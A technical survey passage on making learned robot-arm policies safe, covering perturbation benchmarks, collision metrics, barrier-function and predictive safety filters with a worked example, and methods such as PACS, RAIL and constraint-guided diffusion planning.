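While the sorting arm carries out one chunk, a moving hand can travel 20 cm. The evidence that replanning more often helps is mixed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a simulated benchmark that changes a task before or during a run. In one experiment, several policies faced five kinds of disturbance, including a moved target and a blocked path. Average success was 21.6% when they executed each chunk to the end, 24.1% when they replanned halfway through, and 19.2% when they replanned after an eighth of it. Some policies did better with short replanning intervals and others with long ones.

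New images also help only if the policy uses them. When the target moved mid-run, OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none with images frozen just before the move. Pausing the robot after a disturbance helped more, raising average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of five policies, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points. The gains may have come from disturbances that pass by themselves, such as a blocked view. If the gains hold on real arms, safety mechanisms that stop the robot briefly may reduce task success less than one might fear.

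### Changes that the recordings did not cover

A policy learns how pixels relate to joint commands from recordings made with particular camera positions. If someone moves the camera, a block that has not moved appears elsewhere in the picture, and the policy may send the gripper to the wrong place. The arm does not slow down, because nothing in the policy's output marks the scene as unfamiliar.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. They varied seven factors in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, one at a time and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them.

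| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |

The wrist camera moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object, which probably explains why removing it hurts performance so much when the outside camera moves or the lighting changes. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs when the outside camera was blacked out.

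Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, apparently because they had little influence on what the robot did. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. This is worrying because a spoken correction such as "leave that one" would presumably have little effect either. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) therefore includes tests with random words and with an instruction from another task.

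Newer models are better in some respects. The w²VLA model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses only 1.6 points of its success rate on LIBERO-Plus when the lighting changes, but camera changes still reduce its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies under more kinds of change, 22 fixed before the run and 20 that occur during it. Changes before the run reduced average success by 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the policy, and changes during the run reduced it by 17 to 33. π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of runs without changes, 66.7% with changes before the run and 73.8% with changes during it. Some policies still made the grasping motion after the object had been removed.

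Extra training data helped with some changes more than others. π0.5 was trained further on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested on other tasks under the same kinds of change. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera. Demonstrations can therefore teach a policy to get around an obstacle, at least in simulation, if they include that situation.

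Results for combined changes are harder to interpret. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs under one change and 92.5% under another. If the failures were independent, it would succeed in about 65% of runs under both changes, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. Five quite different policies all succeeded in between 9% and 13% of runs on this combination, so the combined scenes may have been barely solvable for any policy.

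### Counting collisions as well as successes

The perturbation results above are success rates, so they don't count collisions on the way to the goal. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out the same gap in navigation research, where the usual measures for robots that follow spoken or written directions cover arrival, path length and similarity to a reference route, but not collisions.

Benchmarks that do count collisions differ in design. *VLSA* (2025) notes that objects rarely get in the arm's way in the original LIBERO tasks and introduces a version that provokes collisions. It reports the share of collision-free runs separately from success, and a run continues after a collision. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has 75 trials in five groups, one of which places a simulated person in the workspace. According to *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), most earlier benchmarks treated safety as one attribute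 among many and measured it, if at all, by occasional collisions.

The clearest evidence that success rates can miss unsafe motion comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested 24 policies. In simulated kitchens, five policies run under the same conditions succeeded in 43.1% to 81.9% of rollouts. For each policy, 45% to 48% of the successes were unsafe, so unsafe successes rose with the success rate, from 20.0% to 37.7% of all rollouts. In the study's other 18,000 rollouts, most of them on the tabletop, 58% of failures broke a safety condition, compared with 22% of successes.

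Some of the violations are due to the tasks. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy violated a condition. Either the task is very difficult to do without hard contact, or the condition is too strict for it.

The share of safe kitchen rollouts also depends on the force limit. It falls from 49.1% to 26.3% if the limit is 100 newtons instead of 200, and rises to 76.8% if the limit is 500. Moderate changes to the limits changed the ranking of the policies much less than they changed the percentages, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how often a robot would do damage.

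Excessive forces were brief, with a median duration of one control step (50 ms) on the tabletop tasks and four steps in the kitchens. The force rarely built up gradually, so a monitor that waits for a trend would give little warning. The simulator computes contact only once per step, which smooths short peaks and makes their size partly an artefact. Fan and colleagues therefore repeated the count without force violations shorter than two steps. For the tabletop policies with more than 90% success, 10–22% of rollouts were still unsafe, as were 26–46% of the successful kitchen rollouts.

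The automatic labels appear to match human judgments. In *SafeStage*, human judges watched 240 simulated rollouts without knowing the program's labels. They agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program reported, and the program found 98.8% of the violations the judges reported.

### Evidence from real robots

Nearly all the results above come from simulation. Real tests stay small because, as *X2Real* (2026) notes, each trial needs a robot, someone to reset the scene and someone to watch for danger. They are also hard to reproduce because laboratories use different robots and procedures. Simulated success carries over to real robots to some extent. For policies trained only on real data, results on the 120 tasks of *RoboLab* (2026) correlate with results from real-world benchmarks. This correlation concerns task completion and does not show that simulated contact forces are accurate. *Active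 Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats real tests as the gold standard because simulators do not fully reproduce appearance and physics.

Tests on physical robots confirm that policies are sensitive to a new setting. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) installed a released version of π0 on their own arm, and it failed every preliminary test. They had to train it further on 20 demonstrations from their laboratory before they could use it. *RoboColosseum* (2026) links several test sites and has evaluators make blind comparisons of pairs of policies on tasks the policies were not specifically trained for.

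Unsafe successes also occur on hardware. In a pilot by Fan and colleagues with a small arm called the SO-101, four of the 26 successful rollouts were unsafe. The team judged safety from video, checking two of their eight kinds of condition. With so few runs, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be anywhere between about 6% and 34%.

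## Checking and correcting motion as the robot executes it

At each control step, a safety filter checks the policy's proposed command against the robot's measured state and changes or replaces the command only if it is unsafe. An engineer can add a filter without retraining the policy, and a proof about the filter holds whatever the policy outputs.

Such a proof usually shows that the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts inside it never leaves. Checking the next position for collisions does not ensure this, because a robot arm can be clear of a person's hand but already moving too fast to stop before reaching it. A filter has to look ahead in some way, and the main methods differ in how they do this and how much computation they need.

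### The barrier condition

A control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. Let h(x) be a function of the state x that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot at position p that must stay at least a distance d from a point c, a convenient choice is

h = |p − c|² − d².

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

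dh/dt ≥ −λh,

where the gain λ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If h falls as fast as the condition permits, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−λt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Far from the obstacle, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the robot may only move along the edge or away from it.

Turning this into a limit on commands takes a model of the robot, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f(x) is the motion without any command and g(x) is the effect of the command. The chain rule then gives

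∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −λh(x).

At any given moment, u is the only unknown in this inequality, and it enters linearly. The filter picks the command that satisfies the inequality and differs least from the proposal:

minimise |u − u_plan|² subject to the barrier condition.

This is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in about a millisecond. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in this form and its guarantee that a robot starting in the safe set stays there. The guarantee holds only if, in every state, at least one command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition.

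### A correction worked through

Suppose a small robot at (0, 0) takes velocity commands. An obstacle has its centre at (1, 0), the robot must stay 0.8 m from that centre, and the gain is 1 per second. The policy proposes a velocity of (0.5, 0.2) metres per second. Then

h = 1² − 0.8² = 0.36,

∇h = 2(p − c) = (−2, 0),

dh/dt = −2v_x.

The condition is −2v_x ≥ −0.36, so v_x may be at most 0.18. The proposed velocity would reduce h by 1.0 per second, almost three times the permitted rate, and would take the robot inside the 0.8 m limit after about 0.4 seconds. The filter changes the velocity to (0.18, 0.2), the nearest permitted value, which slows the approach without changing the sideways motion.

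With a gain of 0.5 the limit on v_x would be 0.09. With a gain of 3 the filter would leave the proposal unchanged at this point, then step in later and more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the gain in the same way for robots that act in discrete steps. At one end of the gain's range the filter only checks that the next state is safe, and at the other it damps the motion long before the edge.

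The robot can also stay safe but get stuck. If the policy proposes (0.5, 0), straight at the obstacle, the filter reduces it to (0.18, 0), then keeps reducing the speed until the robot comes to rest 0.8 m from the obstacle's centre. The condition does not steer the robot left or right. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, and cases where the filtered robot circles forever or drifts away without limit.

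The proof assumes that the filter updates the command continuously and that the model is exact. If the robot held the command (0.18, 0.2), it would cross the limit after 1.4 seconds, so the filter has to run again well before then. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that disturbances can push the robot out of the safe set, but that it stays within a somewhat larger set. In the example, an unmodelled drift of 0.05 m/s towards the obstacle could bring the robot about 5 cm closer than the required distance.

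The obstacle's motion has a larger effect. If the obstacle approaches the robot at 0.5 m/s, the condition becomes −2(v_x + 0.5) ≥ −0.36, so v_x can be at most −0.32 m/s and the robot has to back away. A filter that treats the obstacle as stationary would still send the robot forward at 0.18 m/s.

### Barrier filters on robot arms

Checking a single distance to an obstacle is not enough for a robot arm, because the forearm can hit something the gripper avoids. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covered the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and gave each its own barrier condition in a single quadratic program. The system locates the object to avoid with a depth camera, fits an ellipsoid to it at the start of the run, and then moves that ellipsoid by tracking points from image to image. On a laptop processor, 99% of filter steps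 took at most 2.2 ms.

The policy was π0.5, and the simulated hazards included some that stood still and some that moved at 50 mm/s. Averaged over six conditions, the share of runs in which the arm disturbed the hazard fell from 65.6% to 27.3% with the filter, and safe success rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. Disturbances include any run in which the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. The share of runs in which the arm touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

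Perception errors explain part of the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 300 mm, the largest distance tested, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without the filter, 30.3% when the filter used only the hazard's starting position, and 22.4% when the filter tracked the hazard. The rate was still 18.4% when the filter used the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. In six of 624 runs, the model that names the hazard gave the wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

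Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. The theory requires a fixed hazard, exact geometry and continuous updates, and the real system has none of these. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. If no command satisfies all five conditions, the system carries out the policy's command unfiltered.

The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* applies the barrier condition to a whole action chunk and includes a slack variable, an extra term that allows violations but penalizes them. The filter therefore always returns actions, but they may be unsafe. On a real robot, it steered the arm around a bottle that the unfiltered policy knocked over.

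### Whether a safe command will exist at the next step

A filter is recursively feasible if every command it permits leaves at least one safe command available at the next step. Without this property, a robot can obey the filter at every step and still reach a state where no safe command is available.

A robot moving at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², that is 0.25 m. If an obstacle is 0.1 m straight ahead, the distance is still positive, but no command can prevent the collision. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety conditions and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For robots with linear dynamics, they derive tests that show in advance where the quadratic program will keep having a solution.

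In the braking example, a better barrier function is h = s − v²/(2a), the distance left after a full stop. Under full braking both terms shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, and braking is always an available safe command. Such a function is rarely possible to write down for an arm among obstacles, because it has to account for every joint limit and obstacle at once.

Predictive filters avoid the formula by planning ahead at every step. They search for a sequence of future commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed command and ends with the robot in a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still. The robot carries out the first command, then the filter searches again. The remaining commands still lead to a safe stop, and the robot can add "stay still" at the end, so the filter always has at least one valid sequence for the next step, provided that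 the model is right and no obstacle has moved into the way. This property is called recursive feasibility.

A predictive filter has to solve a larger optimisation problem than a barrier filter. For a seven-joint arm, a barrier filter chooses seven numbers, while a predictive filter that looks 20 steps ahead chooses 140 and must meet collision conditions at each step. The arm's shape makes those conditions nonlinear, so the solver may take much longer or fail to find an answer in time. A failed search need not be dangerous, because the robot can follow the sequence stored from the previous step.

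Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does most of its computation before the robot starts. For each state x, it computes a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it uses the best possible commands under the worst possible disturbances. For the braking robot, V is s − v²/(2a). The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, so a filter based on V can let the policy control the robot until V is close to zero and only then apply the best command.

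Looking up V takes little time once it is known, but computing it usually means solving an equation on a grid over all states. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, counting angles and velocities, and a grid with 50 cells for each would have about 6 × 10²³ cells. Exact solutions are therefore practical only for systems with a handful of variables. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) connects the two theories through functions that serve both as a value of this kind and as a barrier. Other researchers train a neural network to approximate such functions from data, which avoids the grid but usually leaves them without a proof of safety.

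### Why a sideways correction hurts a learned policy

A classical planner can replan from wherever a filter has pushed the robot, but a learned policy is only reliable near its demonstrations. In the worked example, the filter turns the robot's direction of travel from 22 degrees to 48 degrees off the line to the obstacle. The next camera image may then show a position that no demonstration passed through, and the policy's errors begin to compound.

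Action chunks add to the problem. The 0.32 m/s velocity change in the example shifts the sorting arm by 6.4 cm in the 0.2 seconds before it replans. If the policy outputs relative movements, as many policies do, the remaining actions in the chunk start from the wrong place, and the gripper may close beside the block.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier filter on the gripper of a real arm in two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, each with an obstacle on the direct path. They trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task in which obstacles stood nearby but never blocked the way. Without the filter, both models collided in all 20 runs of each task. With it, neither collided, but π0.5's success rate fell from 30% and 45% on the two tasks to 5% on both.

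Huang and colleagues then varied the routes while keeping the same filter and the same number of demonstrations, 200. In one version, operators took curved, left-hand and right-hand paths with no obstacle. In the other, they steered above, left or right of an obstacle in the way.

| Safe success with the barrier filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
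| Direct routes only | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Routes round an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With 20 runs per cell, differences of about ten points could be chance, but the gap between the first row and the other two is too large for that. Some of the skill also transferred between tasks. π0.5 reached 65% on the drawer task after training on 100 direct demonstrations of that task and 100 varied demonstrations of the sponge task.

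The filter was still needed after training on varied demonstrations. Without it, 80% of runs in the sponge task avoided collisions after training on varied routes with no obstacle, and 65% did after training on routes around an obstacle. With obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

### Braking along the planned path

A filter can also change the robot's speed without changing its path. In the worked example, multiplying the planned velocity by 0.36 gives (0.18, 0.072), which satisfies the same barrier condition as (0.18, 0.2). The robot stays on the planned path but arrives later.

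Römer and colleagues based their sorting arm's filter on this idea and called it path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). Slowing the arm can cause problems if it gives the policy observations unlike its training data, so they left velocities out of the observations.

PACS first turns each action chunk into a timed path. It adds up the chunk's changes in joint angle, starting from the arm's current position, to get a series of waypoints, then computes the fastest motion that passes through all of them within limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). PACS does this once per chunk, in about 5 ms. On the real arm, the limits were 1.25 to 2 radians per second for velocity and 10 radians per second squared for acceleration.

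PACS runs its safety check every millisecond. It takes the next short piece of the planned motion and adds a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path. It then computes the reachable sets of the robot and the person for the combined motion. The motion passes if the sets never overlap, or if the arm's energy is low enough whenever they do. The sets account for speed limits, measurement error, a limit on the person's acceleration, the sensor's delay and a bound on how far the arm may stray from its planned trajectory.

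If the motion passes, the arm carries out the next piece and PACS keeps the new failsafe trajectory. If it fails, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop or is already using it. Each failsafe trajectory ends with the arm at rest, which the safety condition always permits. Predictive filters are recursively feasible for the same reason, and here the check includes the person's possible movements.

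The gap at which the arm must start braking depends on its speed. Suppose, for example, that the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and can stop in 0.1 seconds, over 2.5 cm. The person's hand moves at up to 2 m/s, the sensor delay is 20 ms, and the measurement error is 2 cm. The hand could travel 24 cm before the arm stops, so the arm has to start braking when the gap is about 29 cm. At half the speed, the arm stops in half the time, and a gap of 17 cm is enough. Since the check repeats every millisecond, the arm often slows down without stopping, then speeds up again when the hand withdraws.

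Where contact is allowed, the energy threshold serves the same purpose. Römer and colleagues used thresholds of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm might clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the arm's effective mass in the impact were 3 kg, these would correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 3 cm per second.

### What the trials of PACS found

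In simulation, a diffusion policy carried out three standard manipulation tasks while a ball moved over the table. Each method had 100 rollouts per task, and the figures are the shares that completed the task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no safety mechanism | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS controller with braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
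| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, each action planned singly, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Braking itself barely affected success. The same controller averaged 0.70 with braking off and 0.69 or 0.72 with it on, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.70 has another cause. In these simulations the policy outputs gripper positions, and Römer and colleagues think that small inaccuracies in converting them to joint angles reduced success, especially on the task that needs the most precision. PACS averaged 0.69 when it planned a motion through the whole chunk, but only 0.41 when it planned each action separately.

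The barrier-function filter's 0.04 is probably worse than such filters typically achieve. Römer and colleagues compared their method with one existing design, in scenes where something repeatedly crossed the table. Huang and colleagues got 5% to 40% from a barrier filter on a different arm and different tasks, with stationary obstacles, so the direction of the result seems reliable even if the size of the gap isn't.

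Römer and colleagues ran 30 rollouts per condition on the real arm. Besides the sorting and feeding tasks, the arm took blocks from a person's moving hand.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Share of time unsafe, no filter | Safe success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 0.77 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Handover, diffusion | 1.00 | 32% | 0.97 |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 41% | 0.80 |
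| Feeding, diffusion | 0.63 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.79 | 56% | 0.80 |

Every unfiltered rollout had at least one safety violation, while PACS had none in 120 rollouts. Their success rates differed by at most one rollout in 30. In the sorting task, a barrier-function filter had a success rate of 0.43. Its runs also took longer on average, 35.8 seconds against 32.6, because the policy often needed a few seconds to recover after the filter pushed the arm aside. Each step took 0.64 ms to compute with the barrier filter and 0.20 ms with PACS.

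With nobody in the workspace, sorting took 21.7 seconds with PACS and 25.2 seconds when the policy's actions went straight to the arm, with a 93% success rate in both cases. PACS was faster because its timed path runs the joints closer to their limits.

These trials test the software more than the assumptions behind it. Römer and colleagues count violations with the same safety condition that PACS enforces, so PACS prevents them by design. If a person moved faster than the assumed limit, both the filter and the violation count could miss the danger. In the feeding task, the counted runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

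### When the guarantee holds

PACS guarantees that the arm never violates the stated safety condition if several assumptions hold. Position measurements of people and moving objects must stay within the assumed error and delay. People must not exceed the assumed speed and acceleration, and the arm must follow its trajectory to within the assumed tracking error. The sensors must also detect the person. If they miss a hand behind a box, the person's reachable set won't include the hand.

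Engineers can widen the assumed bounds for safety, but this makes the arm slower. In the numerical example above, raising the hand's assumed top speed from 2 to 3 m/s increases the braking distance from 29 to 41 cm, and on a small table the arm might then hardly move while anyone is near.

Path-consistent braking also suits moving obstacles better than fixed ones. If a hand blocks the path, the arm can wait, because the hand will usually move away. If someone leaves a box there, the arm stops in front of it and stays there, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. A barrier filter can steer the arm around the box, provided that the policy can finish the task from wherever the arm ends up. Huang and colleagues use varied demonstrations to try to ensure that it can.

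### Rejecting a chunk and asking for another

For fixed obstacles, a filter can reject an unsafe chunk of actions and let the policy generate a new one. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a stored stopping motion. The policy proposes 32 actions, of which the robot would execute the first 8 or 16. RAIL checks the space the arm would sweep during those actions, then looks for a stopping motion that can follow them. If it finds one, and both the actions and the stopping motion are free of collisions, the arm executes the actions and RAIL stores the stopping motion. Otherwise the arm executes the stopping motion stored earlier, and the policy tries again.

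RAIL checks motion in continuous time because collisions can happen between actions. It divides the motion into short intervals and bounds each joint's angle during an interval using its angle, speed and maximum acceleration. From these bounds it computes a region that certainly contains the arm and must not touch any obstacle. The acceleration limit is an estimate based on the demonstrations plus a small margin, not a physical limit.

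Repeated sampling reintroduces the collision check used by classical planners. In one simulated run, the policy proposed several unsafe plans to reach a can through a narrow gap before it produced one that RAIL accepted. Varied samples help because each new chunk may take a different route.

In two simulated mazes, a diffusion policy without a filter always reached its goal, but only 15% of its runs were safe. Jung and colleagues had deliberately included collisions in the training data to make the test hard. With the RAIL filter, 97% and 95% of runs were safe and successful. The model-based planner that produces the stopping motions achieved only 58% and 49% by itself, because it plans only a short way ahead and got stuck.

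Picking up a can from clutter was more difficult. With the filter, safe success rose from 58% to 68% for a diffusion policy but fell from 62% to 58% for ACT, another policy that outputs chunks. Overall success fell for both, since some of the unfiltered runs had succeeded by pushing things aside. The diffusion policy also needed almost twice as many steps. Jung and colleagues tested several versions of each policy. Adding the filter tended to hurt the versions that had performed best without it, while some weaker ones improved.

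In tests with a real arm among wine glasses, RAIL took about 0.42 seconds per plan, during which a hand moving at one metre a second would travel 42 cm. Jung and colleagues assumed that all obstacles stay still, and located them with printed markers. Because the arm keeps moving while the policy generates the next chunk, RAIL also has to predict the policy's sensor readings at the moment the chunk starts. This is feasible for joint angles and object positions but much harder for camera images, which most current policies use.

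PACS handles moving people but cannot get around a fixed box. RAIL handles the box but not moving people, so neither method alone is enough for a sorting table that has both. An engineer could try running PACS on chunks that RAIL has accepted, but would have to check that the two methods' stopping motions do not conflict.

### Certifying the controller that follows the plan

All the filters so far act while the robot moves. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, verify the motion beforehand. A generative planner has millions of parameters, but tools for proving properties of neural networks can handle only a few hundred neurons. Nath and colleagues therefore leave the planner unverified and verify a small network that steers the robot along a given plan. This network has fewer than 100 neurons and takes as input the differences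 between the robot's state and the next few points of the plan.

Nath and colleagues first sample a plan from the generative planner. They combine the robot's equations of motion and the small controller into one calculation that typically covers 100 time steps. A verification tool then bounds the states the robot could reach from any starting point within a small box, under any disturbance up to a given size. These bounds form a tube around the plan. If the tube avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal region, they add the plan to a library. Otherwise, they discard it.

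When the robot has to move, the generative planner produces a new plan, but the robot follows the most similar plan in the library of verified plans. This keeps some of the planner's variety, such as passing above or below an obstacle, as long as the library covers it. For a robot without disturbances, Nath and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the planner's samples are close enough to a given plan, a library of ln(1/α)/p samples contains at least one of these with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 10% and α = 5%, 30 samples are enough.

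In tests on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the drone executed the planned commands directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller tracked the plan. For flow matching, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5% of 108 plans. Every plan in the library was certified safe, but this does not mean that the planner improved, because plans without a proof are never added.

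The same work illustrates why proofs can find what tests miss. For one drone trajectory, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, while the computed tube overlapped the obstacle immediately. An overlap does not prove that a collision can happen, because the tube is larger than the true reachable set, but it shows safety has not been established.

Certification is slow. Each tube took 52 to 101 seconds for a simple wheeled robot, about one to two minutes for the planar drone, and 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables. Checking stored tubes against a new arrangement of obstacles took only 0.12 seconds, so the robot can react to a changed room if a stored plan still fits, but otherwise it has no certified plan to follow. The proof also depends on the equations of motion and the assumed limit on disturbances, which are much harder to state for an arm that grips and pushes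 objects than for a drone in free flight.

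## Imposing constraints while the trajectory is generated

When a box is left in the sorting arm's path, braking leaves the blocks unsorted, and steering may take the policy into states that no demonstration covers. Both problems arise because the planned trajectory goes through the box. Several research groups therefore apply the constraint earlier, while the model is still refining the trajectory. One method in this section needs a new kind of generator, while the others work with a model that is already trained or need no trained model. None of the methods needs recordings of the obstacle.

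### Correcting the plan early or late

The example of passing an obstacle on the left or the right shows why an early correction helps. The obstacle extends from y = −0.5 to y = 0.5, and the demonstrations pass it at y = −1 or y = 1. Suppose a box now blocks the route at y = 1, so the robot has to keep y at or below −0.5. The model has no information about the box, so half of its samples still end at y = 1.

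One remedy is to move each finished sample to the nearest permitted position. A right-hand sample then ends at −0.5, on the edge of the obstacle and half a metre from the nearest demonstration.

The planner can instead enforce the limit after each of the ten flow-matching steps. A sample that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.45 in the first step, and the correction sets it to −0.5. In each of the next three steps, the learned velocity moves it slightly back towards the centre, and the correction returns it to −0.5. From the fifth step the velocity points outwards, because a point on the left at that stage most likely belongs to a left-hand demonstration. The sample ends at −1.00, on the demonstrated route. An early correction can thus change which route the model generates, whereas a late one only displaces a route that is already determined.

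### Guidance with a cost

Guidance pushes the unfinished trajectory in the direction that reduces a cost, much as Diffuser used the gradient of a reward. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, give a typical version, which they use as a baseline. Their cost adds up how far the robot reaches into a safety margin R_j around each obstacle j:

J(x) = Σ_t Σ_j max(0, R_j − distance between the robot at time t and obstacle j).

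At each denoising step, the algorithm repeats the following update a few times:

x ← x − clip(α ∇J(x), −c, c).

The step size α sets the strength of the push, and clipping limits it to c so that one bad waypoint does not distort the whole trajectory. Kim and colleagues used three updates with α = 0.05.

Each guidance update has a limited size, and the network may undo it at the next denoising step. In the blocked-route example, let the cost be max(0, y + 0.5), so that each update moves y 0.05 to the left while y is above −0.5. With three updates after every denoising step, a sample that starts at 0.5 crosses the centre and ends at −1.00. One that starts at 1.5 never crosses and ends at 0.85, on the blocked side. Stronger guidance would move this sample to the open side too, but another starting point could still fail, and strong guidance can also push the trajectory away from what the model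 has learned.

The measured effect of guidance varies widely. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added two obstacles to a simulated maze that were not accounted for in the training data. The constraint value is −1 at the centre of an obstacle, 0 at its edge and positive outside. Over 100 runs, the worst values for plain Diffuser were −0.983 and −0.894, so at least one plan went almost through the middle of each obstacle. With guidance, the worst value improved to −0.789 for the first obstacle but worsened to −0.979 for the second, and the task score fell from 1.60 to 0.38.

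Guidance did much better on an arm that replanned as it moved than in mazes where the model planned only once. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports that, in a simulated arm task with pillars and extra obstacles, 88% of rollouts with guidance were free of violations, compared with 6% without. In its two maze tests, only 4% and 0% of rollouts with guidance were free of violations. An engineer can therefore use guidance to reduce violations but cannot infer from one task how many will remain on another.

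Guidance can also make a trajectory impossible to follow, because the gradient moves positions that are too close to an obstacle regardless of whether the motors can produce the new sequence. Kim and colleagues raise this objection. In their tests with a simulated tractor and trailer, 43% of runs with guidance had a collision or a jackknifed trailer, compared with 36% when they simply added a large penalty to the planner's cost function.

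### Projection onto the permitted trajectories

Projection replaces the unfinished trajectory x with the closest one that satisfies the constraints. If S is the set of permitted trajectories, then

P(x) = the y in S for which |y − x|² is smallest.

The correction in the blocked-route example was a projection. If a projection at the last step succeeds, the finished plan satisfies the constraints, which guidance cannot guarantee.

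Projection is easy to compute for limits on speed or joint angle but hard for obstacles, because the space around an obstacle is not convex. A point inside the obstacle may be equally close to its left and right edges, and a solver that starts on one side may never find a better answer on the other. Kim and colleagues tried projection in a planner that draws 20,000 candidate trajectories at each of 100 denoising steps. For a simple vehicle among six round obstacles, planning took 33 minutes on average, and with a trailer it reached a one-hour limit every time. This is an extreme case, because most planners project a single trajectory per step. In Giaretta and colleagues' comparison, projection took 1.4 seconds for the arm and 46 and 113 seconds for the two mazes.

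Projecting positions alone has the same weakness as guidance, in that the robot may be unable to follow the result. The remedy is to include a model of the robot in the projection. With x̃_t for the states that the diffusion model proposes and F for the robot's equations of motion, the problem is, in outline,

minimise Σ_t |x_t − x̃_t|² subject to x_(t+1) = F(x_t, u_t), with every x_t safe and every command u_t within the motors' limits.

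Diffusion predictive control with constraints solves a problem at every denoising step much like the one a predictive controller solves when it plans ahead. It then passes the corrected trajectory to the next step.

Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-SafeMPC* that the solver, which uses the diffusion sample as its starting guess, may not find a permitted trajectory in the time available if that guess is poor. Poor guesses are most likely when obstacles move or block the demonstrated paths, which is also when the robot most needs the solver's correction.

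D-SafeMPC therefore applies guidance first and projection second. At each denoising step:

1. The network proposes a less noisy trajectory.
2. The gradient of a barrier function shifts it away from obstacles. The gradient of a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance to the goal and has to shrink at every time step, shifts it towards the goal.
3. The predictive controller projects the result onto trajectories that are safe and that the robot can follow.
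4. The projected trajectory becomes the input to the next denoising step.

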